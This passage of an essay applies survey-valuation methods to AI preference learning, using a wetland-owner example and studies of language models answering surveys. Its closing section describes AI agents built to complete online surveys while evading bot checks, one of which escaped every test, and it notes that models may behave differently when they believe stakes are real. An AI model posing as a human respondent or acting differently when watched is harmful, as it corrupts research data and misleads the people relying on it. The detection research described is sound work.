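Ruth cares about the wetland, but the assistant would learn from her ratings of the short summaries to drain it. Hired raters would add another problem, because they would be guessing what an owner like her wants.

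A designed survey would first tell the owner what lives in the wetland, what draining it would do, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Because she owns the wetland, the survey should ask how much she would accept to lose it. The offer is believable because a neighbor has made it. The assistant could ask whether she would accept $8,000, and ask about higher and lower amounts on other occasions. It could also ask about draining only 5 acres. She should be able to answer "not at any price" or "ask me each time", and explain why. She has good reason to be truthful because the assistant will act on her answer, but she may overstate the amount she would accept if she thinks the assistant will use it to bargain.

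Even this would leave some uncertainty. Ruth cannot be in two randomly chosen groups, so the assistant can run only the easier, internal scope test, and the neighbor's $8,000 may anchor her answers. If she would take $5,000 on Monday and $20,000 on Friday, the assistant should not treat the average as her price. It should decline for now, because she can usually reconsider a refusal but may be unable to restore the wetland. Her answers also leave out what the wetland is worth to everyone else.

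### Should AI systems learn preferences at all?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes their alternative, in which AI systems would be more like tools for particular purposes and each would follow norms that the people it affects could agree on. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses and doctors have different priorities but share ethical principles that an average of their preferences might hide.

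This resembles Sagoff's and Vatn's argument against putting a price on nature, and it works well for Ruth's wetland. A good land manager does not destroy something irreplaceable without asking the owner, whatever her past behavior suggests. The assistant could follow that norm without knowing what the wetland is worth to Ruth. But norms help less when they conflict, and someone still has to find out which norms people accept, often by asking them.

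Companies can also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges outputs against a short list of principles. A principle can cover outcomes that never appear in anyone's behavior, which is an advantage for existence value, but it is hard to agree on what a principle means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came from fewer than a quarter of people. But some who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some meant willingness to state unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, and two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough.

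Public deliberation could settle such differences, or at least expose them. Coyne suggests that a random or representative group of raters could act as a kind of small legislature with real authority over an AI model, if its designers agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Li warns that communities have to organize and explain themselves to participate, which could favor those that already have the means. The survey experiments suggest that deliberation can create preferences as well as clarify them, but this matters less if the aim is to reach a fair decision rather than to measure existing preferences.

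Coyne recommends using different methods for different questions, which seems right. Experts can judge whether a drainage plan will flood the road, Ruth can say what the wetland is worth to her, and the public should have a say in what assistants may do to wetlands in general.

Stuart Russell and others propose that an AI system should stay uncertain about what people want and ask when it matters. Suppose the assistant thinks the wetland is equally likely to be worth nothing to Ruth or $20,000. Draining it would earn her $8,000 but leave her $2,000 worse off on average, so an assistant that can't ask should leave it alone. If the assistant asks and she answers accurately, it drains the wetland only if it is worth nothing to her, for an average gain of $4,000. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it costs her less than $4,000 in time and trouble. An assistant that is certain the wetland is worth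 nothing to her has no reason to ask and will drain it for the $8,000.

But the assistant can't ask about everything on the farm, so someone has to give it a reason to think a place Ruth never visits might matter to her.

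## Language models as substitute respondents and advisers

The assistant might find that reason in what other people have written. Caring about a wetland may leave no trace in Ruth's accounts, but people write to newspapers about wetlands, argue about who should protect them and mourn extinct birds, and language models learn from that text. Researchers have started to test whether a model can answer surveys in place of people or advise a household on how to vote.

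### Six models vote on cleaner rivers

In 2023, the economist Christian Vossler and others published a survey of households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. Respondents voted in advisory referendums on whether to improve water quality at the cost of an annual tax on each household for five years. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, put the same referendums to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

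Each model was told that it was advising a four-person household with a specified income. It could reason before answering but had to finish with a yes or no. An adviser that recommends paying less for strictly more of a good has made a mistake, whereas a person who fails a scope test in this way may just have found the question hard.

The survey rates water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). One policy would improve every area by one level, another would bring all water up to at least Level 3, and the most ambitious would bring it up to at least Level 2. Each policy could apply to the household's own watershed, to one of the same size elsewhere, or to the whole region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the home. The survey used ten taxes, from $20 to $3,000, and three incomes. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination of policy, place, tax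 and income, for a total of 16,200 votes.

Support should fall as the tax rises, but Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes less often as the tax rose when the watershed was elsewhere, but voted yes at almost any tax when it was their household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved as theory predicts throughout, with support falling to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the highest tax.

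The scope and income tests were easier to pass. The models valued the watershed elsewhere less in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score, and in 69 comparisons willingness to pay never fell as income rose. But a yes at $3,000 left a model's maximum unmeasured, so many comparisons had little chance of failing. The hardest scope test required models to value the whole region at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight, although most of those failures could be noise.

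The two newest models were therefore coherent, but their values were far above those of the people in the original survey. The table gives estimated willingness to pay per year. The models were advising a household with an income of $75,000, about the average in the human sample.

| Policy | Watershed | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level better | Own | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
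| One level better | Elsewhere | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| At least Level 3 | Own | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| At least Level 3 | Elsewhere | $95 | $485 | $541 |
| At least Level 2 | Own | $492 | $1,808 | $3,156 |
| At least Level 2 | Elsewhere | $225 | $651 | $801 |

Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. The distant watershed scenario comes closest to testing non-use value, though some households might still fish or swim there. People valued improvements there roughly half as much as improvements to their own watershed. Sonnet 5 put the ratio at 36% to 40% and Terra at 25% to 57%, so the models came closer to people's relative values than to their dollar amounts. The difference in dollar amounts would still change decisions. For example, a policy that improved the distant watershed by one level and cost each household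 $300 a year would fail a cost-benefit test using people's answers but pass using either model's.

The models also reacted too strongly to income. When income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, their willingness to pay grew at least in proportion, with elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. Surveys of people usually find an elasticity well below one. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass all their tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance.

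### Which validity tests carry over

Economists have long had to judge surveys without knowing the true values. Alexander and Kling argue that the checks economists use also suit any question put to a language model when there is no answer key.

| Check | Asked of people | Asked of a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Is the description clear and credible? | Also, could the model be recalling a published study? |
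| Theory | Do answers change with cost, scope and income as they should? | The same |
| Convergence | Do different ways of asking agree? | Do different prompts and formats agree? |
| Reliability | Does the answer survive repetition? | Also, does it survive a new version of the model? |
| Criterion | Do stated values match real payments? | Does the model act as its answers suggest? |
| Incentives | Does the format reward the truth? | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? |
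| Consequentiality | Does the respondent think the survey matters? | Does the model behave differently when it believes the stakes are real? |

The first four checks apply to language models with small changes. The last three assume a respondent with something to gain or lose, so for a model they are open research questions, and the study tested none of them. This gap is serious because Carson's best argument that people mean what they say in a survey is that they may have to pay. A model never pays, so its coherence is weaker evidence than the same coherence in a person.

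The models also did badly on convergence. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead of a vote, Haiku's typical answers ran from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 for a poorer household. Letting it reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and the researchers have not yet tested whether reversing the order changes the votes.

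In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied whether the values that models endorse in the abstract match their choices in particular situations, a question close to the criterion check. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, should come first, and then had them choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas. They call the dilemma choices "revealed preferences", though nobody acted on them. When every question offered only two options, the match between the value rankings from the abstract questions and those from the dilemmas varied widely among models.

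The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out when they ranked the values. The match improved markedly, with the correlation for one large Llama model rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained to support a ranking.

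The models' choices in the dilemmas were the same before and after the first change, so the improvement came from discarding weak answers, much as dropping protesters can make survey results look cleaner. Models avoided a definite answer to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and some avoided all of them. They could not do so in the river study, where every vote had to be yes or no. The researchers did not tell the models whether the household cared about rivers, so "it depends how much this matters to you" would often have been the best advice.

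### Choosing between lives

A model may be better at predicting what people say they want than at advising them. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

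Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's choice is therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another person's choice is.

When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time, while the model was much more consistent, so its result doesn't mean it knows people better than they know themselves. After allowing for this noise, the researchers estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair, and that GPT-5.4 picks it in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning. Both estimates have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

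GPT-5.4 also came fairly close to people on trade-offs. Measured in income, the values its direct answers implied for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of the human values. Reasoning made these values less accurate, though it improved the model's guesses about which life people would choose. Which story came first affected the model's direct answers about five times as much as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction. If order had a similar effect on the river votes, it could explain why some models said yes to everything.

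Abdel Haq and colleagues took care to keep the human and AI data from contaminating each other. A research assistant had written the stories by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. The team queried GPT-5.4 before publishing the human results, so the model could not have read those results. To catch AI agents posing as people, the team told respondents early in the survey how to answer a much later question, and included another question visible only to software reading the page's code. Nobody answered the hidden question, and an AI agent the team tested failed to follow the delayed instruction in all four runs.

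This is good evidence that human writing contains information about preferences that no published study had supplied. But these preferences concern people's own lives, which they write about often and from experience. Much less text describes what an ordinary household would give up for a distant marsh, and people who care about marshes probably write most of it. The model also predicted what the majority would choose rather than what each individual would. Adding a respondent's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. In Ruth's case, it might predict what most landowners want but not whether she wants the same thing.

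### Typical answers and missing people

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a simple table showing how people of a given age, sex, education and so on usually answer. On American social attitudes, the table correctly predicted 59% of individual answers, and the best model only matched it. On values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points worse than the table. Larger models did not solve the problem.

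The models reproduced the overall spread of answers fairly well when asked for it directly, but they misrepresented how people's backgrounds relate to their opinions. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to 67%. A Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), likewise found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

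In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real person in a European survey. A profile explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the synthetic answers as in the human ones. The synthetic answers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers, but their correlation with the actual person's answers was below 0.3. Asking the model again barely helped, because its repeated answers varied far less than the answers of people with the same profile. These results suggest that models flatten differences within groups, rather than between groups as critics often say.

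This fits the life story results, because a model that gives typical answers can predict a majority's choice very well. But an average willingness to pay depends on atypical people. Suppose 90% of people would pay $10 to save the seabirds and 10% would pay $500. The mean is $59, but a model that always gave the typical answer would report $10. The mean in the Alaska survey also depended heavily on a small group. The river study shows that models can also err in the other direction, so there is no simple correction.

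Language models may predict a person's answers better when given more information about that person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built "digital twins" of 500 Germans from a long-running survey with more than 900 answers per person in one year. The best twins scored 78.8% for accuracy on new questions, and their best correlation with people's answers was 0.59. But the accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. In an earlier American study that used a similar score, random answers got 63%, and twins built from hundreds of answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts.

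In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) used five older or cheaper language models to rerun six published political choice experiments on subjects such as climate agreements and immigration. The models sometimes got the direction of an effect right, but did poorly on its size, on differences between subgroups and on individual choices. The models may have memorized some of the published results, so Hung and colleagues treat the overall agreement as an upper limit.

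### What would agreement with a survey prove?

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, conclude that researchers should trust a synthetic panel only after checking it against held-out human answers to the target question. They find that reweighting may fix a panel that represents the wrong people but can't fix one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Correcting the second error requires answers from real people, so researchers still have to run at least a small survey.

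For a consumer product, researchers can eventually check both the model and the survey against sales. Tigre and Souto describe a study in which an older model overstated what people would pay for a laptop with a built-in projector by a factor of about three. For existence value, the only human benchmark is stated preferences. If warm glow or anchoring biased the survey answers, a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the bias. If the model and the survey disagreed, researchers couldn't tell from that alone which was wrong.

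In the river survey, people were willing to pay an average of $316 a year to improve their own watershed by one level, and $300 to improve the whole region, which contains it. The other two policies show the same pattern. This looks like an embedding effect, although the averages are only roughly comparable. Training Terra to match people more closely would bring its values down to a more believable level, but would also teach it to place no extra value on 25 times as much clean water. Models are also trained on text that includes research on scope tests, so a model may pass one partly because it has learned what economists expect.

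Researchers could avoid part of this circularity by testing models where better evidence exists, for example by using them to predict the results of local conservation referendums before the vote. Accurate predictions would support using models for similar ballots, but extending the result to a species that never appears on a ballot would still be an inference. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest the more modest use of helping researchers pilot a survey and decide which features to vary. Ruth's assistant could likewise learn from a model that many people care about wetlands they never visit. The assistant would then have enough reason to ask Ruth about hers, but it still wouldn't know what price to accept.

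### When AI answers the survey

All these comparisons assume that the human answers came from humans. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys coherently and pass common checks for bots. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish such agents from people who get help from a chatbot. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues include an employee of the survey company Prolific and a former adviser to it.

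The estimates differ because they count different things:

- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.
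- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detection tool.
- Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used ChatGPT histories that workers had donated. Of those workers, 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years.
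- *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used language models for open-ended answers.

A person who used a chatbot once counts fully toward the 34% or the 68% but adds very little to the 1%. Guntuku's figure is the most direct, though it covers one high-quality platform and would not count help from other chatbots. Together, the studies suggest that AI answers are still rare on the better platforms and a serious problem on the worst.

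Even a modest share of responses from AI agents could distort a contingent valuation survey. Suppose researchers repeated the Deepwater Horizon survey online, and a tenth of the responses came from agents that voted yes at every price, as Haiku did. The lower-bound mean would rise from $153 to about $181 per household, adding more than $3 billion to the national total. Agents that always voted no would lower both figures. Zhang and colleagues observed a similar shift on a different question. Respondents who failed their tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than respondents who passed did, which noticeably raised the average on the worst platform.

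AI use is also hard to detect in a yes-or-no vote, because some of the best tests examine how people type and a vote requires only a click. Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved questions with a limited set of answers, which the platform's AI detector does not cover. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found that no single method reliably deals with bogus respondents of any kind.

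The cost of running agents still gives surveys some protection. One expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests in advance built an agent that escaped detection, but it took more than 22 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. That protection will weaken if agents become cheaper. Face-to-face interviews would keep agents out, but they take many months and a large staff, as the Gulf survey did.
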